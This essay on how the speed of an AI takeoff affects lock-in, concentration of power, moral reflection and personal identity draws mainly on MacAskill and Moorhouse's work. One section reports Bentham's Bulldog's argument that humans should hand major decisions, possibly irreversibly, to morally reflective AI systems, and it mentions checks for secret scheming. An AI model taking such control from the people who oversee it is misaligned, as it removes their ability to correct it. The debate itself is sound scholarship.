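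Adults might fix their own minds as well. A believer could make his faith immune to any future evidence. Someone could also adopt a preference to obey a certain teacher and to keep that preference, so he would not want to change it later. MacAskill thinks social pressure might push ordinary people, as well as fanatics, into making themselves permanently unable to consider certain views. If the technology spread gradually, most people could see what it did to the first few users, a warning they would not have if everyone got it in the same month.

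The last example is space settlement. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first can keep them indefinitely. Defenders might, for instance, surround a system with dust that would destroy any ship arriving near the speed of light. The first owners could be whoever arrived first, bid the most at an auction, or was chosen by a committee. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would use less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Since nothing travels faster than light, whoever went first could begin to settle space before anyone else could intercept the probes. Slightly faster probes launched later might still overtake them on the longest journeys, but a technological lead when such launches become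 possible could strongly affect who owns space.

In each of these examples, the technology lets people lock something in permanently, and the speed of takeoff affects what they lock in. They would lock in the rulers, beliefs and property that exist at the time, and after a short takeoff those would still be close to today's.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On the trends they describe, the number of "AI researchers" that companies could run grows about 25 times a year, because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it,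 but once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow far faster than it ever has. Some of the obstacles that Thorstad raises, such as experiments that can't be sped up, could still slow the resulting progress.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months, and thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much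 riskier course.

If technology sped up tenfold, people would still think at the old speed. The same events would just happen faster if people's thoughts and conversations sped up too, but without that, it would be like living through a normal century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed timetables. In the United States, an important meeting about authorising the Pfizer vaccine against COVID took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

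Elections have fixed timetables as well. A country that votes every five years holds twenty elections in a century. If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, its voters would have only two chances, rather than twenty, to throw out a government that had handled some new technology badly.

Governments already struggle to keep up with technology, which people who study regulation call the pacing problem. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) give several reasons in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. Developers know more about their technology than regulators do, pay higher salaries, and lobby to keep rules that suit them. Regulators also have to act before the technology becomes hard to change, when they know least about what it will do. Clarke and Whittlestone expect faster science to make the problem worse.

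MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would make good decisions harder, though AI advisers might help. They say explicitly that they aren't arguing it would be worse than slow progress. Harder decisions aren't enough to show that a fast takeoff lowers the ceiling on how good the long-run future can be, because hasty decisions are often temporary. A parliament that passes a bad law in a panic can repeal it. After a one-month takeoff, people could also postpone the big decisions for a century, since the technology wouldn't force them to adopt a permanent constitution.

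MacAskill gives some reasons to expect leaders wouldn't wait. During an intelligence explosion, they would face new weapons and perhaps very persuasive new ideologies. Mass surveillance would help protect the public from these threats, and it would also protect the leaders. Leaders who could live indefinitely would have much more to gain from staying in power, and superintelligent advisers could tell them how. They might even think it irresponsible not to lock in their values. A committed democrat, for example, wouldn't want to risk fascists taking over in 300 years.

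All of these motives would also exist in a slow takeoff, but a fast takeoff would add an emergency. Leaders would face many serious threats in the same few months, before anyone had developed milder ways to deal with them, and would have a good excuse for drastic measures. Whether those measures became permanent would depend a great deal on how many people still had the power to object.

### How speed magnifies a lead

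Suppose two countries are on the same path of AI progress, but one is L months ahead. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times its rival's. With a three-month lead and capability doubling once a year, the ratio is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a ratio of 2³, or 8.

The difference is even larger over a whole takeoff. Suppose capability rises a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, each doubling takes three years, and a leader three months ahead is only about 6 per cent more capable than its rival. If the takeoff lasts one month, a leader with the same three-month lead finishes two months before its rival starts, and is a thousand times more capable during those two months.

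If two countries' economies double at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. If the growth rate itself rises over time, the leader's economy becomes a growing multiple of the other's, even if neither country holds the other back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy model in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²) and one country is one unit of time ahead of the other. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large, or about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. This is why MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others.

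These calculations assume that the gap in months stays the same, that the rival learns nothing from the leader, and that both have similar resources. Copying can change the result completely. If spies can steal each new model and get it running within a week, the effective lead is one week. Even if capability doubles every month, the leader is then only about 1.17 times as capable as the rival, slightly less than with a three-month lead and yearly doubling. But if stealing and deploying a model takes a month, the leader is always twice as capable. The thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, so a country with five times the computing power could still run about five times as many copies.

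Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, and new chip factories are slow to build. MacAskill thinks this would give these countries substantial bargaining power in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. They would probably have less if better software alone could drive the explosion.

A lead in capability also isn't the same as a lead in power. An AI that scores eight times higher on some measure doesn't make an army eight times stronger, and a much weaker country with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. Eventually, progress levels off and the rival catches up. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before then, such as building a missile defence that makes its rivals' weapons useless, or claiming most of the resources of the solar system. A fast takeoff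 gives the leader a larger advantage, but possibly for a shorter time.

Power could also become concentrated within a country. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems could replace those people and be completely loyal to one person. Such systems could help someone already in office abolish elections, and might even let a company at the technological frontier build an army from nothing. All of this could happen without a fast takeoff, but a fast one would give legislatures and courts less time to notice what is happening and pass rules against it.

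MacAskill thinks a dictatorship would be especially bad for the long run. People who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to defend his opinions against anyone who disagrees, so he is less likely to improve them. He could still decide to think hard about his values or give up power, so even a global dictatorship doesn't make any single future certain.

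### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could pass the point of no return before anyone has invented the technology for permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself very likely to survive for ten years, uses those years to become secure for another twenty, and uses those to become secure for another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after a similar idea about ageing, in which people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

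Let h(t) be a regime's hazard, its risk per year of falling at time t. The probability that the regime survives until time T is exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt). If the hazard stays at 0.05 a year, the regime has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the hazard starts at 0.05 but falls as 0.05/(1 + t/10)², with t in years, it adds up to 0.5 over all future time, and the regime has a chance of exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, of lasting forever.

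| Hazard per year, t years after the start | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.05/(1 + t/10) | 71% | 30% | 3% | 0 |
| 0.05/(1 + t/10)² | 78% | 63% | 61% | 61% |

All three regimes look fairly similar after ten years, but their long-run prospects are very different. In the middle row, the hazard keeps falling, but the regime is still certain to end eventually because the hazards add up without limit. To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime needs a hazard that falls faster than 1/t in the long run. Even that isn't always enough, since a hazard of 1/(t log t) falls slightly faster than 1/t but still has an infinite total.

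The formula is well suited to studying takeoff speed, though MacAskill doesn't use it that way. Suppose the hazard falls because technology improves, and let τ be the number of years it takes to fall to a quarter of its starting value. If the hazard after t years is 0.05/(1 + t/τ)², the chance of lasting forever is exp(−0.05τ). That chance is about 22 per cent if τ is 30 years and about 95 per cent if τ is one year. A faster takeoff would help whoever was in power at the start, because it would shorten the period in which anyone could remove them.

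This assumes that a fast takeoff is no more dangerous for the regime in any given year, which may well be false. If the hazard starts ten times higher but falls ten times faster, the total is still 0.5 and the regime's chance of lasting forever is still 61 per cent. Some dangers would probably work this way. If new inventions topple governments, squeezing the same inventions into fewer years wouldn't make them less dangerous. But leaders would age, voters would tire of them, and children would reject their parents' politics no faster than before, so in a fast takeoff much less of this change would happen before the regime became secure.

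The formula also applies to good regimes. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have achieved something like escape velocity. Their liberal values have lasted for 250 years in recognisable form, and could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds those values into AI-run institutions.

### Would the ceiling fall?

Whether any regime could bring its hazard down this far is uncertain. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's own case that this century could be the most important in history, and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

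The historical evidence shows more clearly that people want lock-in than that they can achieve it. MacAskill's examples include the crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But he also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. She died within a few years, and her successor, Elizabeth, outlawed the Mass. The regimes of Hitler and Pol Pot, which he also lists, didn't last long either.

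If AI removes the causes of change, those failures are weak evidence about the future, but nobody has tested whether AI can do this. An AI that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to apply it to situations that its drafters never imagined. If officials reloaded the original copy of the AI to check it, that copy would have no information about those situations and might interpret the text in ways that nobody intended. Still, even an imperfectly stable regime could do lasting damage if it survived long enough to make some other decision that nobody could reverse.

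Even MacAskill's estimate is fairly moderate. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. That is a lot for one century, but it would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

People might also lock in something good. A permanent ban on torturing digital minds would rule out many terrible futures and probably none of the best ones. A constitution could also protect the freedom to change it. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements and began to negotiate permanent ones five years later. MacAskill favours such expiry dates for major new institutions, though he worries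 that people might waste enormous resources competing for influence at each renewal. An AI could enforce an expiry date as reliably as any other rule, so the technology that makes lock-in possible could also keep decisions open.

Bad lock-ins will often reduce the expected share without lowering the ceiling. Suppose a fast takeoff produces a global dictator who has a 1 in 50 chance of reflecting carefully and then sharing power, and that this would lead to a near-best future one time in ten. The chance of a near-best future is then 1 in 500. That is far lower than under almost any free society, but it is above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the ceiling hasn't fallen.

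Further measures could push the chance below the threshold. If the dictator alters his own mind so that he can never doubt his views, only other people can change his course. If he has also designed everyone else to agree with him, and an AI with fixed goals enforces his rules after his death, there may be nobody left who wants to change it. Any one of these measures alone might leave some way back to the best futures, but together they could leave none. For speed to lower the ceiling in this way, the dictator would have to adopt all of them before anyone stopped him. A fast takeoff makes that easier because it can give him a larger lead and bring all the technology at nearly the same time.

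Dividing up space could lower the ceiling even without a dictator. Suppose value is proportional to the resources put to good use. If a group that will never use its stars well permanently gets 30 per cent of them, the ceiling falls to 0.7, however well everyone else uses the rest. This wouldn't happen if the group could change its mind or was willing to trade. Otherwise, a single bad allocation would be enough if nobody could later overturn it. A slow takeoff would give governments more time to agree on a better allocation, though they might not use it. Existing law wouldn't help much in a fast takeoff, because it is still unclear which private uses of space resources the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

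## Could superintelligent systems make up for the time people did not have?

A short takeoff gives people little time to think before they make lasting decisions, but they may not have to do all the thinking themselves. If superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intended, it could do centuries of moral and political thinking in weeks. It might also think better than people do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's comparison of our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do something they weren't built for. They expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each representing millions of years of thought. If so, even a one-month takeoff might leave enough time for reflection.

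### Thought per decision

The argument is easier to test as a formula, though its defenders don't usually write it as one. If T is the calendar time available, s is the speed of deliberation compared with today, and n is the number of major decisions, then the thought available for each decision is Ts/n. At today's speed, a hundred decisions in a century allow a year of thought each. If the same decisions are made in a decade, each gets only about five weeks, unless deliberation also runs ten times faster.

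AI systems could probably think much more than ten times faster than people, but s is the speedup of the whole process, including the human part. Suppose a fraction h of the work on each decision is reading, arguing and voting that people must do at their own pace, while AI does the rest k times faster. Then s = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k). However fast AI is, s can't exceed 1/h.

| Time for 100 decisions | Time for each at today's speed | Speed-up needed for a year's thought on each | Largest share people could do themselves |
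|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | none | 100% |
| 30 years | 3.6 months | 3.3 times | 30% |
| 10 years | 5 weeks | 10 times | 10% |
| 1 month | 7 hours | 1,200 times | 0.08% |

In the one-month case, people would have about seven hours to understand and approve a year's worth of their advisers' work. They could do that a few times, but probably not a hundred times in a row.

The formula leaves out the quality of thought, and an hour of very good thinking might be more useful than a year of deliberation by a parliamentary committee. It also holds n fixed, although people can often postpone decisions. If 90 of the 100 decisions can wait, people can spend a year on each of the other ten within a decade, without any speed-up.

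### Which decisions can wait?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who would postpone everything except alignment. The sceptic argues that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, so nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than we can. They think the sceptic is often right. For example, someone who searches by hand for new drugs today will make little difference if AI soon does the job far better.

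But some problems will arise before superintelligent systems can help solve them. AI might be able to help a small group seize a country before it can help everyone else stop them. Later and wiser systems couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control those systems too. In other cases, people are already setting precedents. Countries are now forming norms about autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

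Other solutions take a long time no matter how good the advice is. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and leaders need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get.

The opportunity to agree on sharing the world's resources exists only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of those resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Even beforehand, the bargain appeals only to leaders who value extra resources less the more they already have. A leader who valued the billionth galaxy as much as the first would value the guaranteed share and the gamble equally.

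Takeoff speed affects some of these problems more than others. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate could be finished during a thirty-year takeoff but not during a one-month takeoff. But a fast takeoff might shorten the dangerous interval between AI that can help with a coup and AI that can help prevent one, leaving plotters less time to act. And in a slow takeoff, if one competitor keeps a steady lead, the likely winner could be clear years before the end. For these two problems, acting before takeoff begins may matter more than having a long takeoff.

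People can also agree to postpone some decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without widespread approval. This would postpone one urgent decision, so that superintelligence could help with it later.

### Would reflection lead people to the same values?

The extra thinking helps only if it leads to good values and people act on them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. It requires people to want whatever is best, even if that turns out to differ from what they now support. Someone lacks this motive if she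 helps the poor because she thinks it best, but wouldn't change course if she learned that something else was better.

If WAM-convergence were likely, a fast takeoff would do little harm to our values. Even a global dictator would probably work out what was good, come to want it and mostly achieve it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't.

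They think that present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after more reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying desires would design very different lives. People have also hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If reflection works like this, doing more of it faster would make people disagree more.

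Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either, because much of it came from people protesting their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and companies might design digital minds that never complain.

People may also not want to hear the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a man who is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would no longer put his partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. A quick explanation might not change their minds, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters. People can also choose advisers who won't challenge them. Government officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often pick advisers for loyalty and shared ideology.

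People might become more altruistic once they were too rich to spend everything on themselves, though the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. A more hopeful possibility is that altruists save more than others and so gradually come to own more of the world. This is one process that a fast takeoff could cut short, if people made the major decisions before the savings had time to grow.

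MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is meant to work whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth will probably seem strange to most people, who might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing guarantees that people with different starting points will reach the same moral views. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement, but it is much weaker if rough agreement is enough, so it depends on their earlier claim that the best futures are a narrow target.

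It is also unclear how much calendar time would help. If careful thinkers would eventually converge on an answer, fast AI systems could find it sooner than we could. If they wouldn't, thirty years of human debate wouldn't bring agreement. Time helps most if AI can find the answer, but the answer is so strange that people need a generation to get used to it before they will act on it.

### Trade instead of agreement

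MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that leave the world better by each side's standards. A minority with the right values might then be enough for a very good future. Suppose most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society with both.

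Trade works less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible. Two religions that want to devote the universe to different gods have little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists of the right kind are about ten times as common among people whose desire for resources never levels off as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is such an altruist, these altruists would start with only about 1 per cent of the bargaining power within that group.

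Threats could make matters worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If bad things count fifty times as much as good ones, spending 2 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats would more than cancel the value of the other 98 per cent. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of what they own to extortion. Some people might not accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

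Concentrated power is the obstacle most closely connected to takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff magnifies the leader's advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse are willing to count on a minority as small as one person in a million, which among eight billion people would be about 8,000 who could trade. But if ten people hold all the power, and each is as likely as anyone else to belong to that minority, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100,000. That is well below the one-in-a-thousand chance needed for a future to count as still open. So if the best futures need such a person, and nobody can later change the rulers' minds or take their power, the ceiling is lower. If the minority is instead one person in a thousand, the chance is about 1 per cent, so the ceiling stays where it was, but the expected share is very low.

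The timing of the bargain also matters. While people are fairly poor, a bargain can satisfy most of them with things they want only a limited amount of, such as health and comfort. Once everyone has those, some may want ever more galaxies, and they will be much harder to satisfy.

MacAskill used to think the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of these arguments moved him closer to 10 per cent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

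### Stopping to think

People could also finish the takeoff quickly and then think at a human pace. Ord and MacAskill have promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what is really valuable before it does anything irreversible. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. If a 10,000-year reflection followed every takeoff, an extra thirty years beforehand would add only 0.3 per cent to the time for thought.

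That condition may well not hold. Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that humanity would first have to eliminate the most serious risks, and he doubts that anyone could keep such a period going for 10,000 years without harm. He also suspects that people may need to do moral philosophy while facing real situations, rather than in isolation from them. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that halting physical progress might make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. The pause could also become a lock-in itself, because people might grow used to a world of debate, and a small group could prolong it forever if ending it required near-unanimous consent.

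More time before superintelligence wouldn't guarantee reflection either. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt to frontier AI development, which they think might have to last for decades. They still rate the risk of a bad lock-in under a halt as medium, the same as for continued light regulation.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a more general goal called viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what those futures look like. Just as people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before choosing a destination, a society can seek things that are useful for almost any future, such as scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill would add conditions that help society choose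 its direction, including a wide range of open options and debates in which better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but there may be others that don't require the world to pause.

If viatopia is the goal, the important thinking doesn't all have to happen during takeoff, as long as the society that emerges can still do it. A one-month takeoff might bring the wealth and scientific knowledge, but it probably couldn't create good habits of public debate, so those would have to exist already. MacAskill says his list is provisional, and the definition leaves unsolved the hard problem of judging whether a society is on track for a destination that nobody can yet describe.

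### Handing the decisions over

If people are the slow part of deliberation, they could hand it over to AI systems. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that they eventually should. He thinks AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and better able to keep up with rapid change. In the formula, a full handover reduces h to zero.

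He wants AI to look for the moral truth and follow it, if there is one, rather than copy present human values. Nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. If there is no moral truth, he thinks AI should act on a compromise between the views people would reach after ideal reflection. If half of people would become totalists, for example, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories.

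Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as a world run on the right values, and that a world nobody steers towards any particular values would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. If both guesses are right, the unsteered world would be worth less than 1 per cent as much as the one run on the right values.

A milder plan would keep humans in charge and give them superintelligent advisers. He objects that a chess amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve Carlsen's play. He also expects people to ignore the most important advice. For example, he thinks most of us would carry on as before if AI systems told us to take wild animal suffering much more seriously.

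A safe handover would itself take some calendar time. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly scheming, have stable preferences and remain willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should also have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and there should be a period in which humans make the big decisions with AI advice. Finding out whether an AI can run a company well for years would take years. The handover could come long after a fast takeoff, but only if the people in power by then were still willing to allow it.

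Many people would object that such a government is illegitimate, even if its decisions are good. Bentham's Bulldog answers that digital minds may vastly outnumber humans, so shutting them out of politics would disenfranchise far more beings than shutting out humans would. He suggests that humans could keep the solar system and much more, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. He also compares handover to representative democracy, in which we already let other people decide for us.

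Voters can dismiss their representatives, which weakens the comparison. He does suggest that an early handover should be reversible, through a legal process that would let humans take back control. But the main reason to hand over control is to let AI do things that most people would refuse to do, and people would be most likely to take back control in those cases. A reversible handover might therefore achieve little more than good advice would. An irreversible one would be a lock-in, so humanity would have to get it right the first time. He and Moorhouse discussed this choice on Forethought's podcast, including the option of deliberately binding ourselves in advance so that we couldn't back out.

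### Who could check the answers?

Handover also requires some way to tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. Researchers can test a forecast against events or check a proof, but they have no comparable way to check answers in ethics. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 per cent. He rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. Even this is a big improvement. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls when language models did so badly that aiming for even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless.

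One of his proposals relies on the fact that good philosophy is often easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to build better systems. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Moorhouse doubts that this would work well enough. Mistakes could also build up. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of recognising real improvement, and a single failure sent the process off course, it would stay on course through ten generations only about 60 per cent of the time. People could check some of the steps, but that would bring back the delay the process was meant to avoid.

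In another proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on forecasting, mathematics and science, then ask those that did best about ethics. This would be a good test of reasoning, but if ethics also depends on starting with the right intuitions, the results might not show which system has them.

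Both proposals therefore face the same difficulty, which Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. Reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with each other, so a brilliant thinker who starts with the wrong values could end up with values that are consistent but still wrong. He suggests looking for answers that very different systems agree on. Their agreement would be some evidence that an answer is right, though weaker evidence if the systems had all learned from much the same human writing. Developers might also reject moral conclusions that seemed too weird, and so settle permanently for something familiar and mediocre.

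If the result of reflection depends heavily on where it starts, thinking faster after a bad start only brings the consequences sooner. Anthropic tries to allow for this in its published principles for its AI model Claude. It hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise a consensus that would grow out of humanity's different moral traditions. If neither exists, Claude should follow the ideals in the document, as people committed to them would refine them. In a one-month takeoff, a few such documents, written beforehand by a few companies, might be the starting point for everything that followed. Thirty years of human debate would also start from present beliefs, but it would include those of many more people.

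## Is some value available only if the change is gradual?

A sudden transition could limit how good the future can be if some good things have to grow out of what came before them. Two people who meet today, for example, can't have a forty-year friendship by next week, however well they get on. This limit could remain even if people get everything else right, so that nobody seizes power, no bad values become permanent, and the AI systems that advise people are good at ethics.

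Parts of this argument appear in debates about human enhancement. Put together, it needs three premises:

1. Some goods require continuity between the people and cultures that exist now and the ones that come later.
2. An abrupt transition breaks this continuity, and a gradual one doesn't.
3. Nothing that people gain from the abrupt transition, or create after it, makes up for the loss.

If all three premises are true, the break itself causes damage that wise decisions afterwards can't repair. But they are premises about changes in people and how they live, so they apply to a fast takeoff only if human life changes about as fast as the machines do.

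### Becoming someone else

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that a large enough improvement in a person's abilities could be bad for that person. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises his case and tries to answer it. Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it takes someone's abilities up to or just beyond what is now humanly possible, and radical if it takes them far beyond. He accepts some moderate enhancements but rejects all radical ones.

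Agar's main reason is that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge their lives. Someone whose mind had become vastly more powerful might find her old achievements and experiences boring, and have little reason to remember them. Agar thinks this would split her life in two and in effect end her earlier self. She might love her new life, but he thinks we should judge the change by our current values, because those are the ones we have when we choose.

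People who weren't enhanced could lose something too. Unenhanced scientists would know that answers to their questions existed but wouldn't understand them. Sports fans enjoy feats they can imagine attempting, and might not care about superhuman ones. Agar also worries that enhanced people would have a higher moral status, and might treat everyone else roughly as people now treat animals.

Brennan replies that these are objections to making the change in one jump. One generation could adopt a moderate enhancement and get used to it, the next could adopt another, and so on, until people have abilities that would look radical to us but only slightly unusual to their parents. Brennan adds that each enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the person's starting point, measured at the age of two or later. Some enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood,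 when a person has few settled values to lose. People would also vote on each stage and could stop at any of them.

If each generation raised some ability by 20 per cent, a roughly sixfold increase would take ten generations, or about 300 years. A thirty-year takeoff would leave time for only one such 20 per cent increase. So if people must change no faster than this, the one-month and thirty-year takeoffs are both far too fast, unless people change much more slowly than AI does.

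Brennan's plan also avoids transforming people partly by letting them die first. If a woman dies at eighty and her great-grandchildren have remarkable minds, she hasn't kept her identity through the change. Brennan accepts that people alive today probably wouldn't benefit. The plan may preserve continuity between generations, but it doesn't help any particular person survive into the future.

### Is it still you?

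Whether a person could survive radical enhancement depends partly on what personal identity is. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) uses Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of it. On the intuitive view, if a surgeon replaced half your brain with silicon circuits, there would be a definite answer to whether the person who woke up was you, and the answer would depend on something beyond your body and psychology, perhaps an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, there would be nothing more to find out once we knew how much of your body and psychology had carried over. Whether to call the patient "you" would then be partly an arbitrary choice, like whether to say that England was the same nation before and after 1066.

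Parfit thought that if the revisionary view is right, identity isn't what matters. Suppose a single copy of your mind on a computer would count as you. If technicians made two copies, on separate computers, they couldn't both be you, because they would be distinct from each other. Neither would have a better claim to be you, so you would have ceased to exist. But it would be absurd to treat this as death when one copy alone would have been as good as ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that we should care about the psychological connections themselves, though less than we normally care about survival, and less still as the connections get weaker.

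Weir thinks this creates a dilemma for people who hope to become posthuman. The hope of living on in a better world makes sense only on the intuitive view, because personal survival matters so much only on that view. But people usually argue that uploading, or moving one's mind onto a computer, would preserve a person because it preserves patterns of memory and character, and that argument assumes the revisionary view.

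The dilemma bears on the size of the change more than its speed. David Chalmers offers an argument that speed makes no difference. He imagines replacing a brain with silicon 1 per cent at a time. He suggests that you would surely survive the first replacement, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. The later steps are like the first, so you would survive them too. The whole process could then happen in minutes, or all at once, and it's hard to see why the timing should make it fatal.

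Weir finds the argument unconvincing. He could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the work of the cells they replaced, but this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve a person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also takes two objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. Friends and family might be sure that the patient had survived, but they would be equally sure about a perfect replica. And even if someone was conscious throughout, the person at the end might not be the one who was there at the start.

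If these objections work, they count against slow replacement as much as fast. On the intuitive view, a person might disappear somewhere between the first and the last 1 per cent, even if each step took a year. Nobody would notice, so the chance to stop between steps wouldn't help either. Some transhumanists hope that superintelligent AI will work out which procedures people survive. Weir doubts it, because on the intuitive view no amount of information about brains and behaviour settles where a person has gone.

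Weir concludes that people who care about survival, or about psychological connections, should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible. That is a reason to stop early rather than to make the same changes more slowly.

### What small steps preserve

On the revisionary view, a gradual change preserves a large overlap between each stage of a person's life and the next. Suppose a person keeps 95 per cent of her memories, aims and habits at each step, and nothing she loses comes back. After twenty steps, she has kept 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of what she started with. Losing the other 64 per cent overnight would have left her equally far from where she began, but on the gradual path each stage still shares 95 per cent with the one before it.

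Small steps preserve relationships between neighbouring stages. Parents can understand their children, teachers can pass on a craft, and people can see roughly what they're agreeing to. These things are valuable, and a sudden jump could destroy them. But many small steps can still break the connection between the first stage and the last. If we want our distant descendants to love our music, share our jokes or care about what we cared about, losing these things in twenty small steps is as bad as losing them all at once, and harder to notice.

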